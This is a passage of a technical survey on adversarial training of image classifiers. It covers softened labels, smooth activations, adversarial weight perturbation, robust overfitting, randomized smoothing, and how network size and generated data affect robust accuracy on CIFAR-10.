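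The gradual budget contributes more to clean accuracy than the two label-related parts combined. Replacing it with a constant 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.5 points and accuracy at 8/255 by 2.9 points, but slightly increases robustness to GAMA at 16/255.

The last row uses no schedule and neither of OA-AT's special examples, so it should resemble plain AWP training at 16/255. Both have a clean accuracy of 71.6%, but under GAMA at 16/255 this version scores 25.9% and plain AWP scores 15.9%, so something else in the recipe must account for the ten points. OA-AT perturbs the weights using an attack of double size, but removing that from the full method lowered the GAMA score at 16/255 by only 0.1 points. A more likely cause is that OA-AT's training attack maximises cross-entropy, which makes it stronger than the TRADES attack. The weight on the KL penalty may differ too, so this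 isn't a clean comparison. Still, anyone whose TRADES network gets worse at 16/255 can try changing the attack's loss first, since it takes one line of code.

OA-AT gives no special treatment to hard images, meaning those that the network misclassifies even without an attack. The mixed target can even weaken the training signal toward the correct label on these images, because it includes the network's own mistaken prediction.

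### Softer labels for attacked images

Mixed targets are one way to replace an attacked image's original label with a list of probabilities. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives a reason to do this at any budget. An attack distorts what the image shows, so the right probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the clean one. Copying the clean label therefore adds label noise, which the paper links to robust overfitting. Zhou and Pei describe the paper's remedy as mixing the original label with the softened prediction of an adversarially trained network on the attacked image.

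Softening usually means dividing the network's scores by a temperature τ before turning them into probabilities. Scores of 5, 2 and 0 for three classes become 95%, 5% and 1% without softening, and 52%, 29% and 19% with τ = 5. The order stays the same, but the probabilities of the second and third classes now carry information that the network in training can learn from.

Other methods get their labels from a separate "teacher" network, and researchers have disagreed about which teacher to use. LTD and LBGAT use a network trained on clean data. ARD, IAD and RSLAD use a larger robust network, and their papers describe predictions from a cleanly trained teacher as harmful. Zhou and Pei gave all five methods a clean teacher and trained networks of two sizes on CIFAR-10.

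| Method | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD | WideResNet-34-10, clean | WideResNet-34-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 83.92% | 51.71% | 86.84% | 56.83% |
| ARD | 80.11% | 48.60% | 88.84% | 58.22% |
| IAD | 79.82% | 49.71% | 87.65% | 60.65% |
| RSLAD | 86.93% | 46.00% | 87.91% | 60.46% |
| LTD | 80.85% | 50.80% | 84.42% | 58.80% |
| LBGAT | 77.85% | 45.80% | 88.70% | 59.64% |

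A clean teacher lowered accuracy under PGD for every method on the small network and raised it for every method on the large one. Zhou and Pei conclude that clean predictions are good labels but hard to learn under attack, and that a small network can't learn them without help. The individual differences are less reliable than the overall pattern. In another comparison with an identical baseline, LBGAT scored 49.6% under PGD instead of 45.8%.

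To explain why clean predictions should help, Zhou and Pei imagine classes with two features each, such as the ears and the tail of a cat. Most images show both features, but some show only one. Clean training learns both, because each new feature fixes some errors. In adversarial training, a newly learned feature is easy to attack at first, so it raises the loss on every image the network could already recognise by the other feature. If those images are the majority, training may never pick up the second feature, and images that show only that feature stay misclassified. Zhou and Pei use numbers they chose to show that this can happen, but they don't show that it happens in real networks.

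Their own method, CKTAT, tries to make the clean teacher's labels easier to learn. It starts the robust network from the teacher's weights and then minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T^{\tau}(x),\,S(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),\,S(x')\big)$$

where T^τ(x) is the teacher's softened prediction on the unaltered image and S is the network in training. The original label no longer appears in the loss. With τ = 5 and β = 6, CKTAT had a clean accuracy of 83.5% on CIFAR-10 and 51.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.5% and 50.1% for HAT in the same tests. Setting β to zero gave 86.5% and 50.0%, which is a good exchange for a system that rarely meets an attack.

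The temperature accounts for a good part of this. Raising τ from 1 to 5 increased clean accuracy from 81.6% to 83.5% and accuracy under PGD from 53.4% to 56.8%. Starting from the clean weights added about one point to each. This may not be reliable at larger budgets, since Shaeiri and colleagues found that starting from clean weights didn't enable the model to learn on MNIST at a budget of 0.4.

CKTAT takes its labels from the unaltered image, so a frog that an attack has turned into a passable deer still gets the teacher's probabilities for the original frog image. These better labels help with features that adversarial training fails to learn, but they don't resolve the conflict that OA-AT was designed to address. The mixed labels from *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* take the attacked image into account. So does the confidence-calibrated training of Stutz and colleagues, which softens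 the label according to the size of the change. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) tries to avoid the trade-off by adding a dummy class, which changes the set of possible answers as well as their probabilities.

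## Smoothing the network and its training

Softening an attacked image's label is one of several quite different techniques that researchers call smoothing. Each makes something different smooth:

| Technique | What it makes smooth |
|---|---|
| Smooth activation functions | The network's output, as its inputs and weights change |
| Surrogate attack | The adversarial loss, as the weights change |
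| Weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation | The loss close to the final weights |
| Softened labels | The target probabilities for each image |
| Randomized smoothing | The finished classifier's prediction, as the input changes |

Smooth activations and surrogate attacks help the optimiser find good weights. Smoothing the weights or the labels mostly limits robust overfitting. Randomized smoothing is a separate defence that works at prediction time and comes with a guarantee.

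### Smooth activation functions

ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones on unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) argues that this jump matters more in adversarial training because it uses gradients to compute the attack as well as to update the weights.

Suppose a unit's input is −0.05. The slope there is 0, so the attack's gradient ignores the unit, although a small push would switch it on. The weight update ignores it too. Xie and colleagues replaced the slope with that of a smooth approximation, Parametric Softplus:

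$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\big(1+e^{\alpha x}\big),\qquad f'(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}$$

With α = 10, the slope is 0.38 at −0.05 and 0.62 at 0.05. At −0.5 it is below 0.01, so the function differs from ReLU only near zero.

They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with single-step attacks at 4/255 and tested it with PGD-200 at the same budget. In the first four rows below, the network still computes its outputs with ReLU, and only the gradients change.

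| Version | Clean | PGD-200 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU throughout | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Smooth gradients for the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Smooth gradients for the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Smooth gradients for both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| SmoothReLU for outputs and gradients | 69.4% | 40.3% |
| SiLU for outputs and gradients | 69.7% | 42.3% |

Better attack gradients make the training attacks stronger, which usually raises robustness and lowers clean accuracy. Better weight updates improved both robustness and clean accuracy, and lowered the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59. A network that kept ReLU but was three times deeper reached only 39.4% accuracy under attack.

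Two controls support the idea that ReLU's kink reduces robustness. SmoothReLU outputs zero for every negative input, as ReLU does, so its gain can't come from responding to negative inputs. The second control used ELU, whose slope at zero is continuous when its parameter is 1 and jumps by more as the parameter rises above 1. Raising the parameter from 1 to 2 lowered robust accuracy from 41.1% to 33.2%, while a version without the jump lost only half a point.

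CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 were mixed. Softplus raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points, and GELU, another smooth function, raised it by 0.7. But SiLU, the best choice on ImageNet, did significantly worse than ReLU. Its training error was 4.1% higher, so it had made optimisation harder. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) cites a later study of training settings that again favoured smooth activations over ReLU. Smooth activations are worth trying, but on small images it makes sense to start with Softplus and compare training errors.

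### The kink in the adversarial loss

A smooth network still doesn't have a smooth adversarial loss. Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*, show this for linear regression with squared loss, where the model and the loss are both perfectly smooth. With standard normal inputs, true weights θ₀, noise variance σ² and an L2 budget, the expected adversarial loss is

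$$\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2+\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2+2\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\|\theta\|\sqrt{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2+\sigma^2}$$

The last term has a kink at θ = 0 because it contains the length ‖θ‖. A similar kink traps the weight at zero in the single-weight model of collapse when the budget is large. Under an L∞ budget, there is a kink wherever any weight is zero. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) notes that the inner maximisation makes the TRADES loss non-smooth too.

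Their remedy is a surrogate attack, which shrinks the perturbation where the loss hardly depends on the input:

$$A_\xi=\frac{\|g\|}{\sqrt{\|g\|^2+\xi^2}}\;A$$

Here A is the full attack, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and ξ is a small constant. With ξ = 0.001, a gradient of length 0.01 leaves 99.5% of the attack, and one of length 0.0001 leaves 10%. Xing and colleagues prove that, with enough data and suitable settings, the surrogate loss falls at every step and training approaches the lowest possible adversarial loss.

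In a simulation with ten input values and a budget of 3, the loss kept fluctuating under the full attack but fell steadily under the surrogate. By the formula above, however, the optimal weights in that simulation are all zero at any budget above about 1.2, so the surrogate run was moving toward a model that ignores its input.

A CIFAR-10 test is more encouraging. Xing and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-1 at an L2 budget of 3.0, six times the usual budget and about 30 times the ε* they later measured for PreActResNet18. Over ten runs, the surrogate attack gave slightly higher accuracy under attack and much higher clean accuracy. L∞ training is harder to smooth this way because it needs a much smaller ξ, and therefore a lower learning rate and more steps.

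### Robust overfitting

On four datasets, Rice and colleagues measured how much robust accuracy is lost by keeping the final weights instead of the best checkpoint. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD for both. The L∞ budget is 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet, and the L2 budget is 128/255.

| Dataset | L∞, best | L∞, final | L2, best | L2, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
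| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | – | – |

Lowering the learning rate more smoothly didn't prevent the decline in robust accuracy, and it made the best checkpoints worse. TRADES overfits too, with robust accuracy falling from 55.9% to 49.4% in one run. Wider networks were more robust overall but had the same kind of gap between the best and final checkpoints.

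On a given dataset, larger budgets make overfitting worse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared CIFAR-10 runs at 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 and found much milder overfitting at 2/255. Across datasets, the ratio of the budget to ε* is a poor predictor of how severe the overfitting will be. SVHN loses 6.6 points at 1.6 times ε*, while CIFAR-100 loses 6.7 points at 8 times ε*.

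Early stopping is the simplest cure. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the PreActResNet18 checkpoint that did best on them under attack. Its robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, against 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the run. Runs that continued to the end with other regularisers all finished lower:

- 51.2% with cutout, which masks out a patch of each image.
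- 50.9% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.
- 47.0% with an L1 penalty on the weights, and 44.8% with an L2 penalty.

Early stopping also often leaves a network that has fitted only about 60% of the attacked training images, and the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy often doesn't have the best clean accuracy, as *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) points out. A method that prevents the decline could let training continue for the remaining epochs.

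The non-smooth loss is one possible cause of robust overfitting. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) gives an upper bound on the gap between training and test loss that grows with the number of training steps. Part of the bound shrinks as the training set grows, but the part that comes from jumps in the gradient doesn't. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* describes the parameter behind that part as proportional to the budget. This matches the observed pattern, but an upper bound can be far above the actual gap. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), robust overfitting disappeared with enough extra data.

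### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, θ′, and updates it after each training step:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The usual decay rate τ is 0.995, according to *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022). The weights from 200 steps ago then count about 37% as much as the newest ones. With batches of 128, 200 steps are about half an epoch on CIFAR-10. The averaged copy of the weights doesn't affect training and adds almost no computation. Averaging is meant to cancel the fluctuations of individual updates and bring the copy near the centre of a low-loss region.

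*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* reports clear gains from averaging, even without robust overfitting. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* finds that the benefit depends strongly on τ and on the epoch at which averaging starts. But the averaged network also overfits, because after the learning rate drops it averages weights that are getting worse. Averaging can therefore supplement early stopping but can't replace it.

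### Adversarial weight perturbation

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), Wu and colleagues moved a network's weights in random directions, generated new attacks on the images at each point, and plotted the loss. The loss surface was flat up to the best epoch, then became sharper as the gap between robust accuracy on the training and test sets widened.

Adversarial weight perturbation, or AWP, trains the network to keep a low loss even when its weights shift slightly in the worst direction. For each batch, it works as follows:

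1. It attacks the images with PGD, using the current weights w.
2. It holds the attacked images fixed and takes one step in weight space that *raises* their average loss. The shift v in each layer can be at most a fraction γ of the length of that layer's weights.
3. It computes the ordinary training gradient at the shifted weights, w + v.
4. It undoes the shift and applies that gradient to the original weights, w ← w − η∇L(w + v), where η is the learning rate.

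If a layer's weights have a length of 20 and γ is 0.005, they can move by at most 0.1. The limit is relative because the absolute size of a layer's weights means little. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the output unchanged.

This small shift makes little difference in a wide valley of the loss, but in a narrow one it reaches a point where the loss is steep, and the update then moves the weights towards a flatter region. Training takes about 8% longer.

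The table shows accuracy under PGD-20 for PreActResNet18 networks trained at 8/255.

| Dataset | Standard, best | Standard, final | AWP, best | AWP, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.4% | 44.5% | 59.1% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.2% | 20.8% | 30.7% | 30.3% |

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) almost eliminated the late-training decline in robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and cut it by more than half on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, it raised final robust accuracy from 44.4% to 54.7%. The gain in peak accuracy was smaller, from 52.8% to 55.4% in a run with a smaller γ, so most of the benefit is in the late epochs. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise attributes AWP's gain mainly to a reduction in robust overfitting.

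AWP also improves accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test. On a WideResNet-34-10, it raised that accuracy from 52.6% to 54.0% for standard adversarial training and from 53.1% to 56.2% for TRADES, while clean accuracy changed by less than a percentage point.

A flatter loss surface doesn't always make the network more robust, though. With γ at 0.02, the surface was flattest, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. Random weight shifts, used in place of worst-case ones, flattened the surface only when they were at least 0.6 times as long as the weights, and shifts that large damaged training.

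### Labels that the network memorises

*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) attributes robust overfitting to one-hot labels, which give one class 100% and all others zero. These labels don't suit every attacked image, as *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* also argues, and they suit photographs close to the decision boundary least. The network learns the easy images first and later memorises the unsuitable labels of the hard ones, which distorts its predictions on new images.

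Deep networks can memorise attacked images. Dong and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained a WideResNet-28-10 with TRADES at 8/255. It reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on those labels. Standard adversarial training failed to converge on them because its gradients changed too abruptly, a problem Liu and colleagues describe as gradient scattering. It did converge when the loss used only clean images at first and gradually shifted to attacked ones.

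Their evidence that memorisation causes the overfitting is less direct. Overfitting was absent at small budgets, where the original label should still fit the attacked image. Two networks trained from different random seeds also ranked the training images by adversarial loss in much the same order (rank correlation 0.85), so which images are hard seems to depend on the dataset. Both findings are consistent with the explanation, but neither shows that the labels of the hard images are wrong.

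The simplest way to soften the targets is label smoothing, which takes a share α of the probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the true class gets 91% and every other class gets 1%. Label smoothing softens the targets equally for clear and ambiguous images.

Dong and colleagues instead use temporal ensembling, which keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each unaltered training image. The loss under attack becomes

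$$L\big(f(x'),y\big)+w\,\big\|f(x')-\hat p\big\|^2$$

where p̂ is the running average for that image and w rises to 30 during training. Suppose the average for an ambiguous photograph is 60% cat and 40% dog. Predicting 100% cat under attack would bring the cross-entropy down from 0.51 to zero, but the penalty would be 30 × (0.4² + 0.4²) = 9.6. The network does better by staying unsure.

Several label methods have been compared on CIFAR-10 using a ResNet-18 and an attack budget of 8/255. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) introduced one that uses the network's own predictions to correct the labels during training. Another combines labels from teacher networks with weight averaging.

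| Method | Clean, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 83.8% | 47.7% | 41.8% |
| Label smoothing | 82.7% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Self-adaptive training | 82.8% | 50.2% | 49.7% |
| Teacher labels and weight averaging | 84.8% | 50.4% | 49.8% |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.4% | 50.6% | 49.6% |

Most of the decline remains with uniform smoothing, but methods that adapt the target to each image nearly eliminate it. These methods gain about three points over early stopping with one-hot labels. Their AutoAttack results are so similar that clean accuracy is a better basis for choosing between them.

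*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) complicates this explanation, because it found that deliberately adding label noise at rates above 0.3 was very effective at preventing robust overfitting. If the random labels keep changing, the network can't memorise them, which might reconcile the two results. But the finding also suggests that almost anything that stops the network from fitting its training labels exactly will help.

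Recent work hasn't settled the cause of robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes it to the training objective. It proposes BETA, in which the attack maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one and the network minimises a different loss. The thesis claims in one place that BETA eliminates robust overfitting and in another that it mitigates it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a common framework for overfitting in clean, single-step and multi-step training, which it argues researchers have treated too separately. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes robust overfitting as a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

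### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing changes how a trained network makes predictions. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no attack of L2 length below R can change that answer, where

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

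Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The formula requires p above one half. If σ is 0.25 and at least 90% of noisy copies get the same class, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Because p is estimated from a finite sample, the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%.

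Unlike a PGD score, this guarantee doesn't depend on the strength of any particular attack. But each guaranteed prediction takes thousands of passes through the network, and the network has to work well on noisy images, which usually means training on them.

The guarantee covers only small L∞ budgets. An attacker who may change each of d input values by ε can move the input an L2 distance of ε√d, so a radius R covers only ε = R/√d. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, and a radius of 0.32 covers about 1.5/255. For an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is 388, and the same radius covers 0.2/255. Larger pictures stay recognisable under more noise, which offsets some of this loss.

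Covering 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with p = 0.9 would require a σ of about 1.36. That is more than the whole range from black to white, and hardly any photograph would remain recognizable under that much noise. Randomized smoothing is therefore suitable when the L2 budget is modest and a proof of robustness is needed, but it is a poor choice for a large L∞ budget.

### Too little data and conflicting labels

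Smoothing can't make up for a shortage of examples. Xing and colleagues also studied linear regression with far more input values than examples. For every positive ξ, the adversarial training loss went to zero while the test loss approached that of a model that always predicts zero. The optimiser worked well, but the data didn't determine the right weights. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that robust learning can require significantly more labelled data than clean learning, even in simple models.

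An additional assumption about the solution can make up for some of the missing data. In one theoretical analysis, an L1 penalty, which pushes unneeded weights to zero, recovers the right model if only a few input values matter. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty raised a WideResNet-34-10's robust accuracy from 50.3% to 54.3% and its clean accuracy from 82.9% to 84.8%. Rice and colleagues had less success with an L1 penalty on a smaller network, whose best checkpoint was still two points below early stopping.

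Smoothing doesn't resolve conflicting labels. Like CKTAT, temporal ensembling takes its target from the unaltered photograph, so the target stays the same even when an attack changes what the image shows. AWP doesn't change the target. At a training budget of 16/255, it worked well only as part of OA-AT, which also changes the attacks and the targets.

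## Enlarging the network and the training data

Xing and colleagues also recommend a different architecture, usually a larger one, and more training data. Smoothing, new losses and weaker attacks change neither the network nor the training images. The best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen from 47% in 2018 to about 75%, and new architectures and more data probably account for most of the increase.

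Enlarging the network and enlarging the training data work best together. A large network easily overfits 50,000 images, as Xing and colleagues warn, and a small network can't make full use of millions of images.

### Why robustness takes more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model to show how far the two requirements can differ. Each input has d values and belongs to one of two equally common classes. Inputs from class +1 are centred at a vector θ of length √d and inputs from class −1 at −θ, with independent normal noise of standard deviation σ added to every value.

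Take d = 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 image, with every entry of θ equal to +1 or −1 and σ = 4. A single value is a poor clue, since its sign matches the right class only 60% of the time. The learner averages its n training inputs, after reversing the sign of those from class −1:

$$w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i$$

It then predicts the sign of w·x. With a single training example, w·x for a new input from class +1 has a mean of 3,072 and a standard deviation of about 940, so the prediction is wrong 0.05% of the time.

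An L∞ attack lowers this score by ε‖w‖₁. After one example, most of w is noise, and its entries have an average size of 3.3 instead of 1. A budget of 0.25 therefore lowers the score by about 2,530, leaving only 540 of the original 3,072. More examples average out the noise in w, which gives the attacker less to exploit. A direct calculation gives these approximate error rates:

| Training examples | Clean error | Robust error at ε = 0.25 | Robust error at ε = 0.5 |
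|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 28% | 98% |
| 4 | Near 0 | 0.04% | 26% |
| 16 | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.003% |

Schmidt and colleagues prove the general pattern. If σ is at most of order d^(1/4), one example is enough for a clean error below 1%, and a robust error below 1% takes at most on the order of ε²√d examples for budgets ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. When σ is of order d^(1/4), no learning algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing under attack with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples. At a fixed budget, the number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows roughly with √d, while clean accuracy still needs only one.

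The proof of the lower bound shows why a better algorithm can't help. After n examples, the best available estimate of θ has entries of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)). If all the entries are smaller than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract the estimate from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1, which removes everything the examples revealed about the difference between the classes. These two fixed perturbations, one per class, work against every classifier trained on those examples.

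The theorems are about Gaussian data rather than photographs and leave the constants unspecified, so they can't be used to calculate how many images CIFAR-10 would need. But experiments by Schmidt and colleagues show the same kind of gap. Their wide CIFAR-10 network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified 47% of attacked test images correctly. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 images including its extra set, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

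MNIST is an exception because its pixels are nearly black or white, so a classifier can undo most attacks by rounding them. In a version of the model with binary inputs, rounding makes one example enough for robustness too. Adding a layer that thresholds the pixels greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

### Unlabelled images

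Much of the extra data doesn't need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into the ordinary classification error and a stability term, which measures how often an attack changes the prediction. Only the classification error needs labels. The penalty in TRADES also measures stability without using labels. Zhai and colleagues report that unlabelled images improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

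Carmon and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, turned this into a procedure called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled images. These guesses are the pseudo-labels.
3. Run adversarial training on both sets together, with a loss like TRADES.

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* supplemented CIFAR-10 with 500,000 images selected from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, and gained over five points of robust accuracy. Clean classifiers on CIFAR-10 are more than 90% accurate, so most of the pseudo-labels they assign are correct. A wrong pseudo-label does limited harm because the stability penalty doesn't use labels.

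In Gowal, Qin and colleagues' runs at 8.8/255, adding unlabelled images raised robust accuracy by seven points and clean accuracy by eight. None of the changes to the loss or the attack improves both measures by that much.

### Generated images

Suitable unlabelled images may not exist for a given task. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a generative model on the CIFAR-10 training set alone, used it to produce millions of new images, and labelled them with a clean classifier. They reached 66.1% robust accuracy at 8/255, about nine points more than the best earlier result without outside data.

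Generated images can help even though the generator is trained only on data that the classifier could also use. Xing and colleagues infer that ordinary adversarial training leaves some of the information in its data unused. A generator also has built-in assumptions about how images vary, and its samples fill some of the gaps between the real photographs.

The quality of the generator matters. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step. It reached 70.69% with a WideResNet-70-16 and up to 50 million generated images.

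Bartoldson and colleagues adopted their recipe, which is a good starting point for anyone with generated data. It combines TRADES at β = 5 with ten attack steps of 2/255, label smoothing of 0.1 and weight averaging with a decay of 0.995. They trained most of their final networks on one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. A network trained on generated images alone still reached 71.7%.

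Some theory suggests that more data could make matters worse. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves for Gaussian and two-valued inputs that more examples can widen the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary models, and works out when the gap begins to shrink. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that a robust model's clean accuracy can rise, fall or change direction more than once as data are added. Neither result is about robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, so these simple theoretical models don't seem to describe what happens there.

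### How large a network has to be

An attack succeeds more easily when a network's output changes steeply with its input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, link this steepness to the number of parameters. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of L2 distance between inputs. Suppose a function with p parameters fits n noisy labels more closely than the noise level, on inputs with d values scaled to a length of about 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant must then satisfy

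$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About n parameters are typically enough to fit n labels, but the resulting function can have a slope as large as √d. A smooth fit needs about nd parameters.

For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. PreActResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, so the bound is √(154/11), or 3.7. For WideResNet-34-10, which has about 46 million, it is 1.8. The bound omits a constant factor, so only the ratio of these two values means much. Still, it suggests that the usual networks are too small by roughly a factor of 3 to 14 to fit the CIFAR-10 training set smoothly.

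But natural images probably don't meet the conditions. The proof assumes isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function of the input is almost constant over most of the data, as it is on a high-dimensional sphere. Average brightness is a smooth function, but it varies a lot between photographs. Images also lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, and replacing d with that smaller number lowers the requirement, perhaps by a lot. The bound also applies only if the network fits its labels below the noise level. Adversarial training that stops early often doesn't reach that level, and neither does training that sees each of several hundred million generated images only once or twice.

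Even a network that fits its training images smoothly may fail on new ones, as the 1-Lipschitz network in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* did.

*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* compares the size of network needed for fitting attacked training images with the size needed for robustness on new ones. It makes three assumptions:

- The input values are bounded.
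- The two classes are more than 2ε apart.
- A network of moderate size, polynomial in d, classifies clean inputs well but isn't robust.

Under these assumptions, a network can assign each training image's label to every input within ε of that image and follow the clean classifier everywhere else. Such a network is accurate on clean test images and fully robust on the training images, but it isn't robust on new ones. Labeling the regions around the training images requires on the order of nd extra parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, and nd is again about 154 million for CIFAR-10.

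Robustness on new inputs can require vastly more parameters. For some distributions that meet all three assumptions, every network whose parameter count is less than exponential in d has a robust test error above some fixed constant. If the exponential is taken literally, the number of parameters needed for d = 3,072 would have over 1,300 digits.

Photographs satisfy the assumptions fairly well. Pixel values are bounded, the separation distances that Yang and colleagues measured exceed 2ε at the usual budgets, and accurate clean classifiers exist. But the theorem only shows that *some* distribution satisfying these assumptions is so hard. Today's robust accuracies don't rule out that photographs are that hard, since the theorem allows a network to be partly robust. However, robust accuracy rises steadily with network size, which suggests that photographs are much easier.

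In practice, the network size required also depends on the attack budget. Schmidt and colleagues needed a wider network to do well against larger perturbations on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, width alone may not be enough, because making a WideResNet-34 ten times wider didn't raise its ε*.

### Scaling laws on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the gain from each route. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, at an attack budget of 8/255. They also varied image quality by using generators with a Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 1.65 to 35.5. FID compares the features that a standard network extracts from generated and real images, and a lower FID is better.

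With N parameters, D training images and an FID of q, one of their fitted laws is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}$$

Here L is the TRADES loss on test images, with β = 5. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training data grow. The last term remains however large both become. Robust accuracy is roughly 1.2575 − 0.7496L, measured against a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to leave accuracy about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does.

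Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16, has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples, which came from 300 million different generated images plus the real ones. With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561, and the law predicts a robust accuracy of 73.6%. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Changing one quantity at a time gives the following predictions:

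| Change to the best network | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.6% |
| Twice the parameters | 74.3% |
| Twice the training images | 74.5% |
| Perfect generated images (FID 0) | 78.0% |
| Unlimited parameters and images, FID 1.65 | 83.7% |
| Unlimited parameters and images, FID 0 | 89.8% |

Doubling the size of the network or the training set gains less than one point at this scale. Better generated images could help more, but no existing generator has an FID of zero.

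The predicted ceiling of about 90% is less certain than its agreement with human accuracy suggests. A second form of the law, fitted to nearly the same runs, gives a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would put the ceiling nearer 87%. The conversion from loss to accuracy also extrapolates a linear fit far beyond the networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. They studied one type of network on one dataset at one budget, so the constants would need refitting for 16/255 or for ImageNet.

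### What the compute buys

Adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about nine times as much compute per update as clean training. Each attack step runs one forward and one backward pass through the network. The backward pass computes gradients only for the image, so it takes about as much compute as a forward pass, and ten steps are equivalent to 20 forward passes. The clean prediction adds one more and the TRADES update adds six, for a total of 27, compared with about three in clean training.

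For these WideResNets, a full training run takes roughly 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, or 1.4 × 10²¹ for the best network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, some 700 million times as many, even with unlimited perfect images. That would take 25,000 H100 processors around 3,000 years.

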